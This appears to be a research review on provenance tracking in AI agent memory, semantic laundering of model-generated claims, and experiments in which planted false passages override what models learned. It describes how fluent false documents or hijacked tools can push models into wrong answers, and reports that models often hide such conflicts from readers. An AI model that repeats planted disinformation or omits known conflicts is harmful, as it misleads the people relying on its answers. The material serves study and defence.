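A technician reports that the thermometer reads five degrees high. A language model compares the report with each stored memory and labels the relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or a duplicate. Fixed rules then correct some of the labels. PACMI marks the memory about the thermometer as superseded. It then follows the links without a language model, marking the temperature as needing verification and the decision about the lenses as historical only. Unrelated memories stay active.

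PACMI keeps the text of every belief, so the agent can still answer a question about what it believed last week. Before the agent answers any question, PACMI uses another language-model call to check whether the question assumes something that is no longer true. For example, "Since the thermometer is accurate, can I skip the calibration?" assumes that the thermometer is still accurate.

On a test of 300 questions about 100 short scenarios, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing method made 29. The links contributed little to this result. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on the question's assumptions, errors on the 100 questions with an outdated assumption rose from 3 to 50. When they stopped PACMI from following the links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Each scenario had only six old memories, and the answering model saw up to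 five entries at a time, so it could usually detect the conflict without the links.

Because the benchmark also supplied the links, the results show what an agent can do with a correct provenance graph, but not whether a language model can build one, as Wang and colleagues state. A method that let a language model rewrite outdated memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly. Hindsight does something similar with its description of the agent's own background, where a new birthplace replaces the old one.

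### Retraction along links that a model writes: Tether

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the links. The paper's system, Tether, is for agents that verify and publish things such as software packages. In one simulated history, a user asks an agent to check a library called grouse v2, which uses a model called aspen v3, which is signed with a key called onyx v4. All three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The agent's memory contains a true record that grouse v2 passed, but that record has no reference to the key.

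Tether records the links early, while the evidence for them is still in view. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten retrieved records, then writes new records. For each verification result, it lists the exact versions the result depends on. When a request arrives, an ordinary program follows these lists through the whole store. If anything a passing result depends on has failed, become unsettled, or has a newer version on record, the program shows the result to the agent as unsettled, and the agent has to check again.

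In the main test, 1,364 of the objects that users asked to publish no longer passed because something beneath them had failed. The agent published 844 of these (62%) when it used the same memory without the links, and 4 (0.3%) when it used Tether. With Tether it made 2.54 verification calls per request, a reported 37% fewer than the 4.05 made by an agent that checked everything. The memory without links required only 1.08 calls, so Tether's added safety comes with more checking. A cruder rule that discarded every earlier pass after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more calls.

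The 37% figure applies when users state the dependencies in the same message that asks for the check. In a smaller test, users sometimes stated the dependencies in a separate session. The agent then published 9.4% of the affected objects if that session came before the check and 22.1% if it came after. The model had missed some links, and the agent published 40 of the 81 affected objects with a missing link in their chain, compared with 1 of the 370 with a complete chain.

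False links did much less harm. When Wang and colleagues added them at a rate of 20%, the unsafe share stayed at or below 0.3%, though the agent made about twice as many checks on objects that were fine. A Tether result depends on everything on its list, so a false link can only give the program another reason to withdraw the result. In the AutoResearch ledger, a false link could leave a bad claim in place. A language model can therefore guess links much more safely in Tether's format.

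Tether's instructions also limit guessing. The model may record a pass only if the verification tool returned one, and may list only dependencies stated in the session or the stored records. In the main test, all but one of the recorded links were true. This suggests that careless reading rarely led to false links, but it is little evidence about pretrained assumptions, because the objects were invented and no model could have learned in pretraining what, for example, grouse v2 depends on.

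The limit on guessing can leave recalled facts out of the record. If the laboratory agent kept its conclusions in Tether's format, the conclusion that batch 12 gave off mostly ethanol vapour would rest on a thermometer reading the researcher stated and a boiling point the model recalled. A model that followed the instructions would list only the reading. If the boiling point later turned out to be wrong, the program would have no link from it to the conclusion. Wang and colleagues did not test dependencies that the model would have to infer.

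### What the evaluations would catch

All of these systems use a language model for some of the writing or judging, and each of those steps could introduce an assumption from pretraining.

| System | Steps that a language model performs | What the evaluation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Eywa | Extracts facts; writes answers | Answers; candidate facts rejected in one audit |
| Hindsight | Extracts and sorts facts; identifies causes; summarises people and things; merges background descriptions; writes answers; extracts opinions from them; judges new facts against old opinions | Answers |
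| PACMI | Classifies how new evidence bears on old memories; checks a question's assumptions; writes answers | Answers; the state of each memory; the memories retrieved |
| Tether | Writes records and links; decides what to check and publish | Unsafe publications; verification calls; accuracy of links |

None of these evaluations tests whether an assumption from pretraining has entered a record that credits only the user. The Tether paper cites an earlier benchmark, HaluMem, for measuring errors in extracting and updating memories. HaluMem would presumably count an unsupported "pure" as an error, but misreading the message could equally have caused it.

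The gap appears to extend beyond these four systems. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries in their June 2026 survey of record-keeping in agents and found that none evaluates the complete provenance chain, from evidence through tools and memory to the final action. Two of the entries are memory benchmarks, and neither checks whether a memory can be traced to its source. One of them is LoCoMo, on which Eywa and Hindsight both report scores. The survey covers only works found by following citations from fifteen starting points, so it may have missed such a benchmark. Yiqi Wang is also the lead author of PACMI and Tether, so the three papers are not independent assessments of the field.

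Part of the difficulty is deciding what a correct record would look like. The survey notes that annotators can reasonably draw different graphs for the same run, for example when a passage was in the prompt but the agent could have done without it. Pretrained knowledge adds another problem because the survey's categories for where a trace can begin include instructions, retrieval, tools, memory and other agents, but not the model's weights. A benchmark built on those categories could mark "pure" as unsupported but would have no category for its source.

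Developers could test extraction directly with fairly little effort. They could send an extracting model many pairs of messages that are identical except that one names ethanol and the other an invented liquid, then compare the beliefs it writes. If "pure" appeared much more often for ethanol, the model's training would be the likely reason.

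## Classifying tools by whether they observe or generate

Eywa could store "Dana distilled pure ethanol" with the researcher's message as its only source, even though a language model had added the word "pure". Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) want to rule out such records entirely. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, they argue that nothing a language model writes should count as an observation, no matter how it reaches the agent or how good the model is. None of the memory systems has a rule this strict.

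They define the warrant of a proposition $P$ as a pair,

$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

where $O$ is the set of observations that ground $P$ and $I$ is the set of inference rules that lead from $O$ to $P$. Someone must have established the rules independently, as with mathematical derivations, verified algorithms and the axioms of a field. A step in an agent's work raises the warrant of $P$ only if it adds an observation to $O$ or a validated rule to $I$. A better-argued answer from a larger model adds neither.

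### How a guess becomes an observation

Romanchuk and Bondar call it semantic laundering when a weakly warranted proposition gains strong warrant by passing through a trusted interface, even though no step added an observation or a rule.

The main example is an agent with a tool named "risk_expert". The tool is a few lines of code that ask a second language model to assess the risk of a task. Suppose the second model replies "High risk". The software around the agent adds this reply to the conversation as a tool result, just as it would add a row from a database, and the agent bases its recommendation on it. An auditor who asks why the agent made the recommendation will find a tool result whose only source is the second model's weights.

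The guess may well be right. Romanchuk and Bondar separate laundering from hallucination because the fault in laundering lies in the status the software gives the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that common agent software makes circular justification inevitable. Their theorem rests on three assumptions about the software:

- It puts the agent's statements and the tools' outputs in one set of propositions, $\mathcal{P}$, and treats them as interchangeable.
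- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It uses a function $A$ to decide whether the agent may assert a proposition, may state it only conditionally, or must refuse, and text from a language model can influence that decision.

The proof takes six steps. LLM1 is the model that runs the agent, and LLM2 is the model inside the expert tool.

1. LLM1 generates a proposition $p_1$, which belongs to $\mathcal{P}$.
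2. The tool passes $p_1$ to LLM2 and returns the reply, $p_2$.
3. By the second assumption, the software accepts $p_2$ as an observation.
4. By the third, $p_2$ becomes an input to $A(p_1)$, the status of $p_1$.
5. Since $p_2$ also belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, a proposition of the same type as $p_1$ determines the status of $p_1$.
6. So the output of the same kind of process that produced $p_1$ has influenced the status of $p_1$, and the justification is circular.

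Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that replacing LLM2 with a stronger model would not help, and that using one language model to grade another is unsound for the same reason.

The proof establishes less than this. Step 4 makes $p_2$ one input to the decision, but step 5 treats it as decisive. Belonging to the same type is also a very weak connection. The first assumption also places database rows in $\mathcal{P}$, so step 5 applies equally to a correct inventory record. Step 6 counts any two language models as the same process. By that standard, one chemist checking another's work would be circular.

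A second model's agreement is stronger evidence for a claim the more often that model endorses true claims relative to false ones. If LLM2 endorses 90% of the agent's true claims and 30% of its false ones, its endorsement triples the odds that a claim is true. If the two models make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages, LLM2 might endorse 90% of the true claims and 88% of the false ones, and its endorsement would barely change the odds. The theorem doesn't distinguish these cases, but a developer could measure both rates.

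Philosophers use the term "epistemic circularity" more narrowly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. Thomas Reid's example was asking a man whether he is honest. The answer is useless because he will say yes either way. A model judge comes close to this when it would approve whatever the agent wrote, and Romanchuk and Bondar cite research that found judges favouring their own output. In their set-up, LLM2 also sees $p_1$ before it answers, which makes easy agreement more likely.

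Their complaint about the record still holds, because "observation" is the wrong label for the risk expert's verdict even if that verdict triples the odds. "A second model rated this high risk" would be accurate and would let someone check how often such ratings are right.

### The three tool classes

The remedy is to give every tool an epistemic class, which settles whether its results may enter the observation set:

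| Class | Examples | May its output count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|
| OBSERVER | Database queries, sensors, outside services | Yes |
| COMPUTATION | Sorting, filtering, verified algorithms | Yes, when derived from observations |
| GENERATOR | Language models | No |

In Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code, a confirmed result from an OBSERVER has strong warrant and a GENERATOR's result is "always weak". The code assigns warrant by source and never examines the content, although they describe this as judging a claim by its content and not by the channel it came through. For example, "Ethanol boils at 78 °C" is strong if a database returned it and weak if a model did.

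A tool's class also doesn't show where the tool's inputs came from. Suppose the laboratory agent recalls 78 °C and asks a calculator to convert it to kelvin. The calculator is a COMPUTATION tool, so software that checks only the class would accept 351 K as an observation, even though the agent recalled the original temperature. The definition of the class excludes this case because the input was not an observation, but enforcing the definition requires tracing where each argument came from. Wang and colleagues recommend recording this in their survey, because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its inputs come from untrusted or wrongly generated values.

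Databases are harder to classify. Romanchuk and Bondar write that a query returns the actual state of the outside world. *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in July 2026, gives database records a confidence of 1.0. But if Dana typed "batch 12: ethanol, 99.5%" into the inventory, a query shows only that entry, not what is in the flask. Dana may have measured the purity, copied it from the supplier's label or pasted it from a chatbot.

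*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) handles this better by separating observed events from attributed reports. The agent's memory must check the device, the capture path and the time before it admits an observed event. An authenticated message can support a report that someone said something, but never a direct observation. The inventory entry would then become "Dana recorded 99.5%". (Scientist AI, a proposed design for safer AI, similarly treats people's claims as evidence to be explained.) He and Yu assign a separate role, "model prior", to what a model knows from training. A model prior can become a hypothesis but never an observation or a report.

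He and Yu tested their rules on 24 hand-written cases. The rules kept all five supported claims and released none of the 19 unsafe ones without qualification, while a comparison rule that relied on source tags released 18 of the 19. The test program left out the checks on where observations and reports came from, so the result gives little evidence about whether those checks would work on real inputs.

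Software can also lose the distinction between tools that observe and tools that generate. *NormCore*, a Python library on PyPI, implements Romanchuk's draft, and its PyPI page presents it as a guard against semantic laundering. The library takes its evidence from tool results, but the page describes no setting that marks a tool as a generator. Unless a developer filters the results first, the risk expert's guess could apparently enter as observed evidence.

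### Whether a track record makes recall evidence

Romanchuk and Bondar call their position anti-internalist, meaning that neither a model's confidence nor the coherence of its argument justifies a claim. Goldman's reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. It is also anti-internalist but leads to a different conclusion about pretrained knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required share of true beliefs well above half, so a model that got 96 of 100 solvents right would presumably count as reliable on that subject.

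*Beyond transparency* (2025) applies this idea to algorithms whose workings nobody can inspect. A person may believe the output if the algorithm is reliable, and the signs of reliability come from outside the algorithm, such as performance measurements and its builders' expertise. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another sign, that people and the system do better together than either would alone.

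Romanchuk and Bondar exclude such evidence by stipulating that the quality of the component that generated a claim cannot affect the claim's status. Yet people trust a thermometer because of its quality, which they establish by calibrating it. The important difference is that a thermometer responds to the flask it is in. If the vapour had been hotter, the reading would have been higher. A model with fixed weights cannot respond to batch 12 unless someone gives it information about that batch. That is a good reason to keep its guesses out of the record of what the flask contains, but it doesn't apply to the boiling point of ethanol, which is the same in every laboratory at the same pressure.

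A tested recollection can even fit Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of warrant. The observations are the model's logged answer and its score on the solvent test, and the inference rule is that this version of the model usually answers questions of this kind correctly. Romanchuk and Bondar might object that this rule is only statistical, but calibrations are statistical too.

Reliabilists have long disagreed about what the test should measure. The same answer can count as recalling a fact, recalling a boiling point, or recalling the boiling point of a common solvent, and the model may have a different accuracy on each. The philosopher James Beebe's solution amounts to using the broadest class of questions that no relevant factor splits into more and less accurate groups. A developer could approximate this by dividing the test questions by how common each compound is, then by how the question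 is worded, and stopping when further divisions no longer change the score. Critics reply that if the divisions go far enough, each class holds one question and its "reliability" is just whether the model answered that question correctly.

The test also needs an outside standard. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who reads her fuel gauge many times, believes it each time, and concludes that the gauge is reliable because it always matches her beliefs. A developer who asked a model for a hundred boiling points and then asked the same model to mark them would be doing much the same thing. One proposed explanation of the problem is that Roxanne's method could never have counted against the gauge. The self-licensing argument is partly right here, because a check that cannot fail adds no warrant.

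Accounts of testimony, the knowledge people get from being told things, support the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts reductionists, who require positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, with non-reductionists, who allow people to believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it. The second view explains why a traveller can trust a stranger's directions to a hotel. But Reid based it partly on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, and pretraining gives a model no comparable disposition, because it rewards probable text. The reductionist standard therefore seems better for models, particularly the version that judges reliability by subject, since someone can be reliable about their taste in music and unreliable about politics.

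Almost all the evidence that people could use to check testimony is itself testimony, which is a problem for reductionism and also affects the three tool classes. The Particle Data Group's table would be strong evidence under Romanchuk's rules if the agent fetched it from a database, although nobody in the laboratory measured the figure. The model's recollection also comes from what other people wrote. The table's main advantage is that a reader can find its publisher, check the published method and report an error.

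### What "always weak" would cost

Under Romanchuk's draft, an agent whose only factual grounds are weak may make conditional statements or refuse. The laboratory agent could not flatly tell a researcher to expect ethanol vapour at 78 °C. It could say "If ethanol boils at 78 °C, expect the vapour at about that temperature", which is accurate but not much help if the researcher asked because they didn't know the boiling point.

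The draft's rule for combining evidence undoes much of this caution, because the strongest ground of a given kind sets the strength for that whole kind. If the agent holds a confirmed thermometer reading as well as the recalled boiling point, its factual grounds count as strong, and the rule lets it assert without qualification a recommendation that depends on both. A safer rule would make a conclusion only as strong as its weakest necessary premise. But then nearly everything a language model contributes would be conditional, including its reading of the evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves hold that interpretation does not automatically preserve warrant, and the agent has to interpret "the thermometer stayed at 78" before it can use it.

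The agent would also be unable to distinguish reliable recollections from unreliable ones. If its recollections of the boiling points of ethanol and an obscure compound are both permanently labeled weak, the label gives it no reason to look up the obscure compound first. The label also cannot improve after a recollection passes a test, even though Romanchuk and Bondar define one warrant as stronger than another when it rests on more observations.

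A strict gate can block decisions that an agent should be allowed to make. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) built a rule that stopped an agent from deciding a case unless the file contained every required type of authority. On synthetic files produced outside the setting in which the rule was written, it stopped every case, including those it should have let through. Salas was testing completeness rather than tool classes, but a rule that treats all model output alike risks the same kind of failure. Romanchuk concedes that the draft's cautious assumptions may restrict too much. He and Yu avoid most of this problem by applying their rules only to claims about the agent, its user and their relationships, so the agent can still use general knowledge such as physical laws.

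### When a model's claim comes back as evidence

Under Hindsight, a researcher could raise the agent's confidence that batch 12 was pure by repeating the agent's own claim. The three tool classes don't prevent this. If the researcher copies the claim into the inventory, a later inventory query is an OBSERVER call and returns the agent's own guess as strong evidence.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, studied whether models can avoid counting such repeats. In their set-up, each source has a visible record of $c$ correct and $w$ incorrect past measurements, and sources answer a yes-or-no question. One new measurement from a source multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by

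$$\frac{c+1}{w+1}$$

A report from a source with 17 correct and 2 incorrect past measurements therefore moves even odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. A summary of that report should not change the odds further. Someone who mistook the summary for a measurement by a second, equally reliable source would raise them to 36 to 1, or about 97%.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on synthetic reports whose text stated which were new measurements and which only relayed earlier ones. When trained only on the correct probabilities, the models shifted their odds by a factor of roughly three on average after eight relays that added no evidence. They also barely distinguished a copy from a new measurement when two reports had the same author and result and differed only in their stated origin. A second training method also penalised any change in response to a relay, and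 required new evidence to have the same effect whatever relays came before it. This method cut the shift after eight relays by about 90%, and the models still responded to new measurements.

The improvement held in a simulation where a more confident model caused more people to repeat its claims back to it. But every prompt included the true links between reports. Pretrained knowledge is hard to handle mainly because nobody has those links.

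He and Yu's rule for independence is a cautious default. Two items count as independent only if each traces back to at least one recognised source and they share no source. A recollection from pretraining presumably has no recognised source, so it could never corroborate anything. If an agent recalls 78 °C and then finds a web page that agrees, the agent would count only the page. This discards real evidence whenever the model learned the figure from somewhere other than that page, but it prevents the agent from counting one page twice.

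If the page copied a model's answer without saying so, an agent following either method would still treat the page as a new source, because it has its own address, author and date.

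## Experiments in which the context contradicts what the model learned

Suppose the laboratory agent retrieves a page that gives the boiling point of ethanol as 78 °C and then reports 78 °C to the researcher. The answer doesn't show whether the agent used the page or its weights, because either would have led to 78 °C. If the page had said 87 °C instead, an agent that reported 87 °C would almost certainly have taken the figure from the page, and one that reported 78 °C would have relied on its weights.

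To create such a contradiction, researchers first ask a model a question with no document in the prompt and record its answer. They then ask again with a passage that contradicts that answer, and record which answer the model gives. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) call this disagreement by its usual name, context-memory conflict. The same taxonomy includes inter-context conflict, in which two passages in the prompt disagree, and intra-memory conflict, in which the model's weights support more than one answer.

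### From swapped names to fluent passages

The early experiments used entity substitution. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that found questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every mention of that answer in the source passage with a different one. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

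They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ the share on which it gave the substitute. The models were versions of T5, an early Google language model, which Longpre and colleagues trained further on question answering. The ratio rose with size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion, on questions whose answers had appeared in that further training. Some of the "memory" in these results therefore came from the further training and not from pretraining.

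The ratio also leaves out the many answers that matched neither source. In one altered passage, "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile". The original answer was "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the models resisted because the altered passages made little sense. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument still suggests that the capital is Washington. They had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support the false answer. They also tested whether the model held the belief they were contradicting. They showed it its own earlier explanation as evidence and dropped the question if its answer changed. The answer changed on 4% of one set of questions for GPT-4 and 17% for Vicuna-33B, a small open model.

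Most models gave up their own answer when the only evidence in the prompt was a fluent passage contradicting it. When the prompt also contained a passage supporting their answer, they tended to keep it, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. The early disagreement over whether models resist contradicting evidence therefore came partly from differences in how well the false passages were written.

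### Three regimes of conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that most of the remaining contradictions between studies come from comparing different situations. In single-source updating, the prompt contains only a document and a question, and the result depends mainly on how coherent the document is. In competitive integration, the model's own answer competes with the document, and the result depends mainly on how often the fact appeared in the training data. In task-appropriate selection, the instructions specify which source to use.

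Jeripity Venkata tested this on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and people. Each "document" was one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
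|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 63% |

The last column covers 100 of the questions. The paper's headline figures for that column are higher, ranging from 6% to 71%, because they exclude answers that matched neither source. Those were about a third of Claude's answers and half of Gemini's.

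The instruction had by far the largest effect on the three commercial models. The subject's fame also mattered once a model had committed to an answer. After doing so, GPT-5.5 abandoned its answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 71% of those about famous ones.

The middle column is harder to interpret than the framework suggests. In that condition the prompt also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may account for some of the drop. Many of the unaided answers were also wrong (GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right and Claude 52%), and a model that guessed has little learned knowledge for the context to contradict. The claim about coherence depends on comparing Longpre's results with Xie's, since Jeripity Venkata didn't vary how well the false sentences were written.

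Instructions also work less well against a full, plausible passage. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When they told it to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its original answer. So each source affected the answers even when the instructions excluded it.

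### What tips the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how stable such results are across 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights. A typical prompt said that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, memorised answers were also more common for countries that people write about more, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Training base models to be assistants reduced their reliance on memory by an average of 13 points in the Qwen3 models, but increased it by 21 points in one line of Ministral models.

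The wording of the question mattered more than any of these. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt was an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Fouilhé and colleagues fed every model raw text, without the formatting that chat assistants expect, so deployed assistants may vary less. Even so, a rate measured with one prompt isn't a fixed property of a model.

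Without any conflicting context, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models recalled none of the book authors in the test. Such a model will seem to strongly favor the context over its memory, but only because it has no memory of the answer.

Researchers disagree about which facts are hardest to override with a contradicting passage. Augenstein reports that facts that change regularly were harder to override than facts that never change, and that this distinction predicted the difficulty better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity did predict it, but that the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not. That number includes every edit to the entry, so for a film it is probably a poor measure of whether the director was ever in doubt. Both results may be right for the questions each study used. If Augenstein's pattern holds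 for an agent's model, then unfortunately a false page could more easily change what the agent says about the boiling point of ethanol, which is fixed, than about who runs a company, which may well have changed since training.

### Whether unaltered models use the directions that steer them

Some researchers have looked for the components that settle a conflict between context and memory, such as attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work showing that heads that favour memory and heads that favour context can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. Other researchers have looked for a direction in a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer computes as the model processes a prompt. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all of those numbers.

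Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found such a direction by running each question twice, once alone and once after a false passage. They averaged the activations at the end of each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ while the model answered:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

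A positive $\alpha$ made the model answer from memory more often, and a negative one made it answer from the passage more often. In Gemma-2-9B, on one set of questions, the share of memorised answers rose from 33% to 81% with a positive $\alpha$, and the share of answers from the passage rose from 53% to 65% with a negative one.

This shows that an experimenter can control the choice, but an unaltered model might still make it in some other way. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying only how a false claim was presented. Some prompts said that the grass is "definitely purple", while others presented this as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B accepted such claims about 90% of the time when they were stated confidently and 14% when they were presented as rumours.

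They first estimated a direction $s$ for authority from prompts in which the claim was true, so that no conflict was involved. Then they measured the value $z$ along that direction in a confident prompt and copied it into the matching rumour prompt:

$$h'_{\text{rumour}} = h_{\text{rumour}} + (z_{\text{confident}} - z_{\text{rumour}})\,s$$

They also made the reverse swap. The copied values came from the model's own unedited runs, so any effect is better evidence about its normal behaviour than the effect of an arbitrarily strong intervention would be.

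Shih and colleagues report that the two swaps had a combined effect of 68% of the gap between the two versions in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, where swaps that fully determined the model's choices would score 200%. On average, a single swap moved the choices by about 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing. The unaltered models therefore do seem to use these activations, but most of the effect of authority must depend on something else. The evidence is weaker for OLMo, where the result barely exceeded the strictest control.

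The directions didn't carry over well to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. On facts about states and countries, a direction learned from one subject distinguished confident from doubtful prompts almost perfectly in the other, but swapping values along it changed the choice by less than four percentage points. These swaps altered one layer at a time, whereas the colour experiment altered eight. A program that labelled answers by reading such a direction could therefore be right that a source sounded authoritative but wrong about whether the model had relied on it. Shih and colleagues only tested models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

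### Two answers in the same weights

All of these experiments treat the model's unaided answer as its one belief on the subject. But a model trained on many years of text may have learned both that one person runs a company and that a successor does. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call this parametric temporal conflict when the model prefers the outdated answer to a plain question $q$ but the newer one once the prompt includes a date $c$:

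$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q), \qquad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

Hossain and colleagues collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one person succeeded another as, for example, head of government, chief executive or head coach. They tested four open-weight base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and each gave the outdated name a higher probability than the newer one in 53% or 54% of cases. To separate conflicts from gaps in knowledge, they also required the model to give the newer name a reasonable probability when the prompt included a date. The threshold was about 5% for each word or word fragment, which is a fairly low bar for having learned the name. Only 101 to 596 cases qualified, depending on the model, so most of the cases in which a model favoured the outdated name were not shown to be conflicts.

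Hossain and colleagues selected cases in which a dated question had already produced the newer name. When a short date was put in front of a differently worded question, the model preferred the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases. Because of that selection, the figure mostly measures how well the effect holds up when the wording changes. But telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42% of cases, so the date itself seems to matter.

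They also copied activations from the dated run into the undated one. Doing this at a single upper layer switched the preference in 72% to 85% of cases, which is further evidence that the newer fact was already in the weights. Finding such conflicts without knowing the answers is much harder. Their detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5.

A provenance record that reads "from pretraining, documents unknown" therefore lacks a date as well as a source. The agent cannot honestly add "as of 2024" just because its model's training data ran to 2024, since the answer may come from much older text. It can put a date in the question and record that it did so, but this doesn't guarantee a current answer.

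### Whether the reader hears about the conflict

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in November 2026: GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. For each question, a language model then wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer.

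On these questions the models mostly adopted the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answer most often. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Those that did were much more likely to keep the correct answer, so readers were least likely to be warned when the answer was wrong. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning, which many chat products hide by default, but left it out of the answer.

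Luo and colleagues also put the documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The requests had no system prompt, so a developer who asked the models to report conflicts might get better results.

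### Deferring to the context or resisting it

A developer could train or instruct a model to defer to its context. The main argument for this is that facts change after training. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final will recall Argentina as champions, but a prompt can include the news that Spain has since won. Deference also suits record-keeping, because a reader can open a document, check it and retract any beliefs based on it. Training a model to defer can improve accuracy too. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to T5's training, the memorisation ratio fell from 27% to 2% on one set of questions, and accuracy rose from 33% to 40% on ordinary questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

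The case for resisting the context is that documents can be wrong, sometimes deliberately. Xie and colleagues suggest that a hijacked tool could return disinformation. A model that always defers would repeat it, and the answer would appear properly sourced in the log. Such a model also couldn't use its own knowledge to check the document.

Which policy gives more correct answers depends on how reliable each source is for the question at hand. Let $m$ be the probability that the model's recollection is right and $d$ the probability that the document is right. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the odds in favour of the recollection are

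$$\frac{m(1-d)}{d(1-m)}$$

Suppose the model gets 96% of common boiling points right, as in the imagined test of a hundred solvents, and pages of this kind are right 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the model's recollection. For obscure compounds, on which the model might be right only 70% of the time, the odds are nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the page. The model has no reliable recollection of the contents of batch 12, so it should defer to the context.

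Sun and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that the right balance depends on the task. In some of their tasks, the correct response was to give both answers and explain the disagreement. When an agent with provenance records notices a conflict, this seems the best default. "The retrieved page gives 87 °C, but the model's learned value is 78 °C" shows where each figure came from and leaves the choice open until someone checks. However, Luo's evidence suggests that models' answers often don't mention the conflict.

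### What a conflict reveals about the channel

Suppose a model reliably answers 78 °C unaided, then reads a page that gives 87 °C. If it now answers 87, the figure came from the page. If it still answers 78, the figure came from the weights. Both inferences require the unaided answer to be stable, so Luo and colleagues and Xie and colleagues discarded questions on which it wasn't. An answer that matches neither figure shows only that the model didn't copy the page or repeat its earlier answer.

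When the page also gives 78, the answer is not direct evidence of whether the model used the page or its weights, since either would have produced it. GPT-5.5 adopted a false sentence 98% of the time in the conflict experiments, but it may not take answers from correct pages at the same rate, because a contradiction may change how the model handles the page. Lou and colleagues found that a direction estimated from conflicting passages steered the choice of source more strongly than one estimated from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant. The page and the weights may also both contribute to an answer.

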